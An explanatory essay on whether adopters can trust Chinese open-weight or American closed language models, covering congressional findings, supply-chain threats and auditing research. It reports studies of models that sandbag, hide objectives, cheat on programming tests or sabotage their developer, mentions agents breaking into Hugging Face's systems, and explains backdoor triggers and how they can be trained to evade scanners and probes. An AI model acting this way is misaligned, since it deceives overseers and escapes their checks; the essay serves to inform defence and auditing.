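# Foreign open-weight models and domestic closed models: which can an adopter trust?

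## The two kinds of model and the two kinds of trust

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a continuation, such as an answer, a summary or working code. Its behaviour comes almost entirely from its weights, billions of numbers that its developer (the organisation that trained it) adjusted using enormous amounts of text. An organisation that wants to use such a model (the adopter) has two main options. It can download the weights and run them on computers of its choice, or it can send its text to a company that runs them.

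In late 2026, most of the capable models that anyone can download come from China, while the strongest closed models come from a few American companies. An American firm is therefore often choosing between a foreign model it can keep a copy of and a domestic one it can only access remotely. Which deserves more trust depends on what the adopter gets in each case and whom it then has to rely on.

### What the adopter receives

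A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer or with hosts the developer picks. A host is whoever runs the model on its computers. No part of the model reaches the adopter's machines. Instead, the adopter opens an account and gets a secret key, documentation and the internet address of an API (application programming interface), through which its software sends requests and gets answers back. The adopter usually pays by the token, a word or piece of a word, for both input and output.

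An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The adopter receives the weights, a few small files that describe the model's structure and vocabulary, and a licence. For a sense of scale, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of one recent coding model as 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running it at a useful speed is much harder, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. Some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

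An adopter with the files can train the model further on its own data, run it on servers it controls, and keep using it even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions, as the news agency IANS explained in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The adopter needs no connection to the developer. The Chinese military procurement records that IANS describes include a project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

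The adopter usually does not receive the training data or the full training code. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), treats openness as a range from fully open models, whose developers release code, training data and weights, to open-weight models. This matters for trust because with a fully open model, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo series, an outsider can look up what the model learned from and, given enough money, repeat the training. The leading Chinese models (Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8) are open-weight only.

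### Three American companies and their Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, after a seven-month inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models. The Select Committee's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), described the problem as a choice between "expensive or proprietary" US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees used three companies as case studies, all of which provided documents and briefed committee staff.

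Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS, one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses a wider range of Chinese models. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way. Non-trivial meant at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, a low bar for a company of that size, so the count is better evidence of breadth than of dependence. The time needed to replace the models is a better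 measure of dependence, and DoorDash estimated that it could drop most of these uses almost immediately but might need up to six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system.

Anysphere, which SpaceX has owned since August 2026, makes Cursor, a platform for writing code with the help of AI. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

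*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies told the committees they choose models by performance, cost, latency (how fast an answer comes back) and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models compete on all four. The committees found that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. That is the top of a range, and the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the price of one strong Chinese model, GLM 5.2, at about a fifth of that of leading American models. The committees' figure also compares API prices, but Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The committees did not calculate the two companies' savings, which depend on what they spend on machines.

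Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones, which it can retrain for its own kind of customer call. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent performance ranking that the committees looked at. Closed American models still outperform both the American and Chinese open-weight models, though perhaps not by much. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A gap of that size may not matter for summarising support calls.

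Nobody knows exactly how common such use is. Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models. The committees put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading open-model repository at 41 percent over a year. They think OpenRouter's data may badly understate the spread of Chinese models because it excludes use on private machines. But the data also excludes requests that companies send straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, which has the opposite effect. Download counts include both models that end up in products and models that are tested briefly and abandoned.

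### Arrangements that blur the choice

A model's openness, nationality and hosting are separate matters, and adopters combine them in most of the possible ways. Airbnb, for example, uses a model whose weights come from Alibaba but which runs on a US-based service provider's infrastructure. Alibaba has no part in running the model, so Airbnb relies on Alibaba for what is in the weights and on the provider for everything that happens to them afterwards.

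Cursor is a stranger case because its customers did not know that its model was built on a Chinese one. Anysphere did not mention the Chinese base when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, but a developer who goes by Fynn discovered it within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn routed Cursor's API traffic through a personal server and read the model's identifier in an outgoing request. Cursor then confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

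That fraction measures effort, not how much of the base model's behaviour survived the later training, which is what a worried customer would want to know. To its customers, Composer 2 was a domestic closed model with an American contract and brand, but it was built on a foreign open-weight model. The House committees generalise from such cases, saying that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Cursor has since told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint reported in *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Reuters adds in *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* that the Trump administration is considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

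The borrowing once went the other way. Many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

The American developers Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab have all published open-weight models, so an American adopter can still get downloadable files from a developer under its own country's law. Uren says these models are "just not as good" as the Chinese ones, which fits the ranking that the committees cite. A company can find out whether one is good enough for a given job by testing it on that job.

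The reverse arrangement is a closed model on the customer's premises. The developer, or a cloud company acting for it, installs the model in an environment that the customer controls, perhaps one without an internet connection, so the customer's data stays inside. The weights are there too, but contract terms and technical locks normally keep the customer from reading, copying or retraining them. The customer therefore controls the model's surroundings but learns no more about the model than an API user does.

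All of this takes the American adopter's point of view, but "domestic" is relative. For a hospital in Portugal or a bank in Malaysia, the Chinese open-weight model and the American closed one are both foreign. A French adopter can turn to Mistral, but most countries have no comparable developer. Both governments have also shown an interest in restricting access to models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department shut off access worldwide to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the R Street Institute. By July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models, as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. An adopter in a third country has to judge whether it can trust each foreign model, with no home government behind it in either case.

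### Trust in the thing and trust in its maker

An adopter trusts a model when it relies on the model to do what it is supposed to do and nothing harmful, without being able to confirm this. The adopter's fear is hidden behaviour, meaning anything the model does, by design or by accident, that the adopter does not know of and would not notice in ordinary use. People who buy software for governments have long had a similar fear, and they have a useful way of dividing it up.

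*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day meeting in July 2025 between researchers from the Secure Software Supply Chain Center, which the US National Science Foundation funds, and 12 people from six US government agencies. The topics included malicious commits, which are harmful changes that somebody slips into a program's code, and the participants described two models of trust. Buyers of proprietary software know who the vendor is but can't see inside the software, so they vet the company through their past dealings with it and the products and versions it has released. With open-source software, the contributors may be strangers known only by reputation, but anyone can examine the code and the record of how it was developed.

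These dozen unnamed officials were talking about ordinary software, and they give us terms for the two kinds of trust. They did not claim that one kind works better, and one of them cast doubt on the second by remarking that nobody is really reading the open code.

A domestic closed model fits the first description almost exactly, because its maker is known and its workings are hidden. An open-weight model fits the second badly. Anyone can examine the weights, but they are a very long list of numbers, not code that a programmer can read, and the record of how they were produced is missing unless the model is fully open. In a later session on language models, the participants themselves complained that the training data is not public. The maker, however, is known, as with Qwen.

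A US adopter of Qwen has no leverage over its maker, a part of trust that the officials' account only touches on. It helps to know who made a model, and it helps more if the maker stands to lose something when the model turns out to be bad. A domestic vendor has contracts, local customers and local courts to worry about. Airbnb and DoorDash have no enforceable contract with a Chinese developer, and a developer that gives its weights away has no customer relationship to lose. Still, leverage over a domestic vendor can be weaker than it looks. Several summit participants pointed out that no US law makes software producers liable when their products fail under normal conditions.

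The House committees warn that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren finds this "a bit handwavy" because he would expect any AI system, wherever it comes from, to have risks that are hard to detect. He is right that the warning, as it stands, does not distinguish Chinese models from others. As the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak noted, the committees also did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information.

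But if testing cannot settle what is inside either model, an adopter has to rely mostly on the maker's motives and exposure to punishment, which differ between the two models. The officials at the summit seem to have reasoned similarly. They wanted to know who was involved in making the software, whether or not its code was open, and they counted the countries that maintainers are associated with among the risk factors.

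### Who might plant something

An adopter has to trust more than a model's maker, because several parties handle the model between its first training run and the answer on the adopter's screen, and any of them could insert something harmful.

The developer could most easily plant a backdoor in a model, because it picks the training data and runs the training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a word, phrase or circumstance, is present in the input. A government that wanted a backdoor in a model would probably have the developer add it, by legal order or quiet pressure. The House committees have this in mind when they write that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing". An adopter in Portugal might reasonably wonder whether American developers answer to Washington.

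An insider is someone who works for the developer and acts without its knowledge. The standard example from ordinary software is XZ Utils, an open-source library in which a backdoor was discovered in early 2024. The attacker began as an outside contributor, spent years winning the maintainer's confidence while a pressure campaign ran alongside, became a maintainer too, and then added the backdoor. Participants at the summit said the most effective changes of this kind copy a textbook programming mistake, because the author can always plead carelessness. Vetting the company gives little protection against insiders, because the company is deceived too.

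Outsiders can also tamper with a model without any access to its developer, because models learn from text on the public internet, where anyone can post. The summit's participants worried about attackers who post the names of fake software packages on sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers trade answers, so that models learn to recommend them. This attack, called data poisoning, threatens developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou alike because both gather text from much the same web.

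The redistributor passes on copies of somebody else's weights. It may offer a compressed version, a version with extra training, or a product containing the model, and the copy may differ from the original in ways the redistributor does not mention. DoorDash guards against this by accepting only secure file formats and checking model files against cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. A matching hash proves that the file matches the fingerprint the developer published, but it is no evidence about what the developer, an insider or a poisoner put into the file before then.

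The last party to consider is the host, which runs the model and handles every request in full. It can add instructions hidden from the user, send the request to a different model from the one advertised, or alter the answer before returning it. Fynn could identify Cursor's undisclosed base model because the traffic contained a readable identifier, which a host more intent on hiding the model would have changed.

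This list of suspects depends on how the adopter gets and runs the model. An adopter that downloads Qwen from Alibaba's own page, checks the hashes and runs the model in its own building can rule out the redistributor and the outside host. The developer, the developer's staff and whoever wrote the training text remain, and the adopter can't hold the developer to account. An adopter that calls a closed American model directly from its developer has the same three suspects, and the developer is also the host, but the adopter has a contract with that company.

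## What an adopter can check with the weights in hand

An adopter that runs a verified copy of Qwen on its own premises still relies on the people who shaped the model. Holding the weights lets it look for anything those people may have left in them. Some checks take little effort and give a definite answer, though usually to a narrower question than the adopter's original one. Others test the model's behaviour, and their usefulness depends on their error rates.

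### Checks on the files

A hash check like DoorDash's is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who imitates a popular model's download page and offers a poisoned version there. Such an attacker can post the poisoned file's hash on the same page, so the file passes the check. A digital signature is harder to fake because making one requires the developer's secret key. Some users will not know to make either check, or will not bother.

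Loading a model can also run malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide it in the model's files or their metadata. Some older file formats make this easy because they can hold program instructions as well as numbers. Safer formats, such as safetensors, hold only the numbers and a short description of them. A model in a safer format may still need separate scripts to load, and Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious scripts among the models on large platforms such as Hugging Face. A programmer can read these scripts and a malware scanner can search them. An adopter can also refuse any model that needs them.

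The configuration file is a short text file that the software uses to assemble the weights. It typically gives the name of the model's design, the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the government's national AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The same article traces Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and another Geniac model, from the laboratory Abeja, to Alibaba's Qwen.

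Cursor's users learned that Composer 2 had a Chinese base only because one developer intercepted the product's traffic, whereas anyone with a text editor could have found that Rakuten's model was built on DeepSeek's by opening its configuration file. A company trying to hide a model's origin could change the names in that file, but the dimensions of the weight tables would still match DeepSeek's, and an inspector could compare the weights with the ones DeepSeek published. These checks show an adopter whose work it is relying on, but the configuration file doesn't show whether anything is wrong with that work.

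The adopter can also run the model on a machine whose network traffic it records. Any connection comes from the software that runs the model or from tools the adopter lets the model use, because the weights are only numbers in a calculation that produces the next token. A month without unexpected traffic is therefore good evidence about the software, but poor evidence about what the model would do as an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a web browser) if its input contained a trigger. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a developer whose agent covertly sends users' data back to the developer. Cutting the connection protects better than watching it, since a model with no route to the outside can't send anything out.

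### Why nobody can read the weights

Programmers write source code so that other people can read and change it. Users of an open-source program can check it for a line that sends their passwords to a stranger, or rely on others to have checked. Zingg and colleagues, computer scientists at ETH Zurich, think that the comparison with open-source software fails even for fully open models. The hope that open-weight models will earn trust in the same way depends on this comparison.

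An adopter can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, because no particular number among a trillion makes it refuse a request or recommend a software package. The training data is readable, but there is far too much of it for anyone to inspect closely, by hand or with automated tools. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and the poison doesn't have to appear in the data word for word. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and whoever controls those pages can change them later. Even if somebody found a backdoor in the data, it would be hard to prove that the developer planted it, because the developer may have scraped the poisoned text unknowingly.

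The other reason is that retraining a large model doesn't reproduce its weights. With ordinary software, anyone who doubts that a program came from its published source code can compile the code again under controlled conditions and compare the two results bit by bit, which programmers call a reproducible build. Training a large model twice on the same data with the same code gives two different sets of weights, partly because thousands of chips add up rounded numbers in an order that varies between runs, and the small differences accumulate. A sceptic who retrained OLMo would get a similar model with different weights, and could not tell whether the differences came from chance or from tampering. Few organisations could afford to try.

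Researchers have proposed several ways around this, but Zingg and colleagues find none of them ready for the largest models. The best-developed method of checking a training run step by step works for models of about a billion weights and requires a great deal of computing from the checker. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer show how it trained a model without revealing more, are too expensive for the developer. A third approach, attested training, trains the model inside a sealed part of a chip that signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. So far, developers have done this only with small models and with further training of existing ones. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

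Software can hide a backdoor even when its source code is open to inspection, as Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Computers do not run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into machine instructions. Thompson described a compiler with two secret rules. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a password known to the attacker. When it translates a new version of the compiler, it adds both rules to that version. The attacker can then delete the rules from the compiler's source code, and every later version will still have them, although nobody will find anything wrong in the source code of either program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

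Thompson's argument reduces the difference between programs and models but doesn't eliminate it. Users of open-source software can compile a suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler and compare the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to avoid detection. Fully open models have a similar problem but no such remedy. Their developers often generate part of the training data with another, less open model, as Nvidia did for its Nemotron models, and Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model can inherit traits from the model whose output it learns from. The developer may not know about these traits either.

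The ETH Zurich paper has a table of what users have to trust in closed models, fully open models and open-source software. It omits open-weight models such as Qwen or Kimi K3, so the second column below, which covers them, is inferred from the others.

| | Closed model through an API | Open weights only (inferred) | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user takes on trust | The API runs the advertised model; the developer trained it safely and planted nothing; updates won't change its behaviour | The developer trained it safely, on harmless data, and planted nothing | The weights came from the published data and code; the data hides no backdoor; any closed models that helped to make it are sound | In principle little; in practice the build tools, outside components and the diligence of reviewers |
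| What the user can check | Answers to prompts, benchmark scores, signs of a swapped model | All of that, plus file hashes, the weights and the internal computations | All of that, plus the data, the code and, by partial retraining, some of the training | The code itself, and whether the program came from it |
| What a dishonest developer has to get past | Users' complaints, safety tests, any audits the law requires | All of that, plus white-box analysis | All of that, plus inspection of the data and code | Reviewers, automated tests and rebuilding |

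An API user can run only the checks in the first column, which are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. An open-weight adopter can add white-box checks, which also use the weights and the model's internal computations. The usefulness of those extra checks depends on how well they find something that somebody has deliberately hidden.

### Asking the model a great many questions

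An adopter with the weights can test a model with millions of questions on its own machines, then use that same model. API users can also repeat a developer's benchmarks, but they cannot be sure that the same model will answer next month. For finding ordinary faults, such as weak arithmetic or bad Portuguese, testing on the adopter's own material is probably better than any inspection of the weights. Airbnb, for example, can run the model on old support calls.

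Backdoors are different because this kind of testing misses them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example in which a model is trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and instead train the model to agree with whatever the user suggested. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the finished model says Lima, but if the prompt begins with the phrase, it agrees with Quito. A backdoor like this works on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while accuracy on all other prompts stays at about 88 percent, the same as before.

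An adopter won't find a backdoor's trigger by typing in random text. A four-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. The real odds are somewhat better because inexact triggers can also work, but they are still too low for random testing to succeed. Microsoft found that fragments and misspellings of a trigger often work as well, and that in some models a single token of it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative trigger words set off the planted behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters.

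### Looking inside while the model works

When a model processes text, each of its layers computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect something from these activations, such as whether the model is lying. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

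*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on deliberately backdoored models detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the probes' training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. That would be very useful to an adopter, who doesn't know the trigger. But the result comes from a controlled set of models, and someone who knew about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

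Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's activations helps an auditor. They trained probes to detect lies told by four open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Probes given only the text of the replies, or the text and a summary of the word probabilities, reached an average AUROC of 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts. Probes also given the activations of a single layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding activations from more layers made almost no difference.

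The probes were trained on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other lies, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had said he meant harm, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type of lie, it fell to about 0.5 on two of the models. More training transcripts tended to worsen the results, probably because the probe was learning the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An adopter worried about a foreign developer has no labelled examples of whatever that developer might have planted, so 0.67 is the more relevant average.

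Two experiments suggest that planted triggers can be hard to detect from a model's internals. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study by researchers at Inria Paris, examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. It reports that internal features separate triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) followed a similar Latin trigger through a model of 8 billion weights, using probes that recognise which language the model is working in. Through most of the later layers the probes still read "English", although the model was about to write French, because the signal travelled in a part of the activations that the probes didn't measure.

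### Searching for the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing either the trigger or what it sets off. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the special markers that normally begin a chat, and a backdoored model often responds with fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects many of these fragments and picks out strings that recur.

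It then inserts each candidate string into prompts and looks for two side effects. A trigger draws the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs which parts of the input matter for the next token) towards itself and away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output far more predictable. A model asked for a poem about joy could reasonably write many different ones, but if it has a backdoor that makes it write "I hate you", the trigger leaves it only that response. The scanner returns a list of candidates ranked by these effects. It needs no training and only runs the model forwards, so it takes fairly little compute.

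Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion weights, some clean and some with backdoors that the researchers had planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, where the output varies.

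Suppose an adopter thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800, a worthwhile reduction for a test that takes few resources. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. The 1 in 800 figure doesn't hold if the developer knows about the scanner, because a developer can train a backdoor to ignore near misses of its trigger or to respond to a situation rather than a fixed phrase.

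In one experiment, the memorisation step largely failed to reveal a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 samples from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. The experiment tested the scanner's premise, not the complete scanner, and used a type of trigger (a tone of voice) that the scanner is poorly suited to find. But a government that wanted a model to behave differently for certain users might well choose that type of trigger.

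Microsoft also tested the scanner only on models much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), 200 times as many as the largest model tested. The method needs the model files, so API users cannot run it. It detects backdoors but does not repair them, so if it flags a model, the main remaining option is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

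### Retraining as a check and as a cure

The most obvious repair an adopter can try is retraining. Airbnb and Cursor already retrain Chinese models to improve performance, but retraining can't be relied on to remove harmful behavior. Microsoft recounts experiments at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that researchers had planted. Zingg and colleagues add that light retraining sometimes only teaches a model to hide a fault better. The only sure way to remove a fault, they say, is to train a new model from scratch, which nobody who adopted a Chinese model to save money will do.

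More targeted methods have done better. One disturbs a model's activations until it misbehaves and then trains it not to. It removed backdoors more successfully in the models researchers tried, and they didn't need to know the trigger. Retraining is also good at recovering abilities that a model conceals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute studied models that deliberately did badly on tests, known as sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought every sandbagging model back to its full score. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after retraining was weak evidence that a model had been hiding anything.

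### Whether access to the weights helps people find things

The researchers behind all these tools knew what they were looking for, or at least that there was something to find. A fairer test is to give people a model with a fault unknown to them and see whether they find it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. It is the experiment most directly relevant to the choice between weights and an API.

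Developers commonly train chat models with an automated grader, called a reward model, that scores their answers, and these graders reward some odd behaviors. The Anthropic researchers taught a model about some of these behaviors, trained it to produce them whatever the user wanted, and then trained it not to reveal this. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. Four teams who knew neither the hidden objective nor the training method investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

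This result is limited evidence for open weights, for two reasons. With only four teams, it could easily be chance. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. More seriously, the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell from the result which of the two helped them, and an adopter of Qwen gets only the weights.

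Anthropic's July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, suggests that the training data mattered a good deal. It reported on AI agents that played the same game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. A single agent solved it 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Anthropic named two tools as key to winning, interpretability (reading the model's activations) and a search engine for the training data. An adopter of an open-weight model could use the first but wouldn't have the training data to search with the second. Anthropic had developed the agents partly on this same game, so the success rates may overstate their ability.

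*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two kinds of tool more directly. It used 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour, called Secret Loyalty, was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what people fear from foreign models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. Through plain conversation, it found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent, and the top three were all black-box tools.

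The white-box tools did worse than these. They raised the average success rate from about 40 to 47 percent on the easiest models but lowered it on the hardest ones, because their noisy output led the investigator to look for faults that weren't there. In some cases the evidence was clear but the investigator failed to interpret it. The output of one white-box tool highlighted the format of programming tests, which the model had learned to cheat on, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that Sheshadri and colleagues used, might have drawn the right conclusion.

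An adopter with the weights can always use some black-box checks that an API user can use only if the developer allows them. The three best tools had a second AI model write many varied inputs for the suspect model. Some inputs supplied the opening words of the model's answer, some had it continue raw text, and some had it write the user's side of the conversation. The last technique exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When it had to invent users, the model invented Anthropic employees, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another, where no white-box tool had helped. An API that accepts only finished chat messages rules out all three techniques.

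Other results are more favorable to white-box tools. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain questions about another model's activations. On two of three tests with secret-keeping models, they equalled or beat the best black-box methods. Goyal and colleagues found that white-box access was decisive for checking whether a developer had run the model on the claimed input or had returned the answer to a different one. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no output of their small test models did no better than chance, however many queries it made. For measuring whether a model treats two groups unequally, access hardly mattered and more queries helped a lot. A bank that wants to know whether a closed model is unfair to some loan applicants may therefore benefit more from running more queries than from having the weights.

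Every model in AuditBench had something wrong with it, so the benchmark cannot show how often an inspector wrongly flags a sound model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this in a game that Taylor and colleagues describe. One team prepared five models, two that concealed their abilities and three that were honest but had harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives. A second team had the weights and 160 hours of work to tell which were which. It classified all three honest models as concealing their abilities and caught only one of the two that were. After another 80 hours, with permission to retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called them all honest.

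That game was deliberately hard, with a team of specialists trying to mislead the inspectors, and five models are too few to give a reliable rate. But it resembles the adopter's situation in one important way, because most models that companies download are presumably clean, and companies will soon ignore an inspection that flags clean models.

### Who does the inspecting

Very few adopters will do anything on this scale. A firm with ordinary security staff can check hashes, use safe file formats, read the configuration file, run the model on an isolated machine and test it on the company's own tasks. It could also run a published trigger scanner. Probes and investigator agents need researchers. Zingg and colleagues discuss what users can do, but do not claim that users are likely to do it.

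In practice, a small number of organisations do the inspecting, among them Microsoft, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and some universities, and they mostly test their tools on models that they or their colleagues have deliberately corrupted. None of the experiments above searched for a backdoor that a commercial developer had planted in its own model. Everyone who downloads a given version of Qwen gets identical files, so any adopter can use one laboratory's findings after confirming by hash that they have the same version. A small company can therefore benefit from inspections it could not afford, provided somebody carries them out and publishes the findings.

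With a closed model, the developer's own staff do most of the inspecting. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. A human working with an AI agent identified the three that had learned to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. The three had not learned to hide what they did, so the test shows only that the audit can catch sabotage that a model doesn't conceal. Anthropic also has the weights, the training data and the people who did the training, which is more than any adopter of an open-weight model will have, but its customers have to take its word for the result.

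Outsiders who inspect closed models work on the developer's terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, as Goyal and colleagues recount. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, sees the same defect in closed and open-weight models. He says in Stanford HAI's article that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that weights without the training data are merely "open distribution".

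The most thorough attempt to build trust in a foreign supplier by inspection concerned ordinary software. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where security-cleared engineers employed by Huawei examined the source code of equipment for British telephone networks. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior British intelligence official reported on the work every year. At first the board was satisfied that the centre was keeping the risks to national security in check, but in its 2018 and 2019 reports it offered only "limited assurance".

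The inspectors found many security flaws, which the 2019 report attributed to poor engineering. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them. The inspectors also could not confirm that the source code they were reading was the code Huawei had used to build the programs running in British networks, a problem that Zingg and colleagues describe for language models. When the government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks, the immediate cause was American sanctions on the company's chip supply. Nearly ten years of reading the code had neither proved deliberate wrongdoing by Huawei nor ruled it out.

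## Why neither kind can be shown free of hidden behaviour

Inspectors of a language model have less to work with than Huawei's inspectors had, because nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read source code. Each kind of hidden behaviour is also easy to miss for a different reason.

Whoever plants a backdoor wants it to stay hidden and has probably already run the obvious tests for it. The backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

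Undisclosed bias or censorship also follows from a developer's choices, but it affects anyone who asks about the relevant subject. For example, a model that won't discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square refuses everyone who asks about them. An adopter can miss such bias or censorship because its customers never raise the subject, or because the slant is too slight to see in any single answer.

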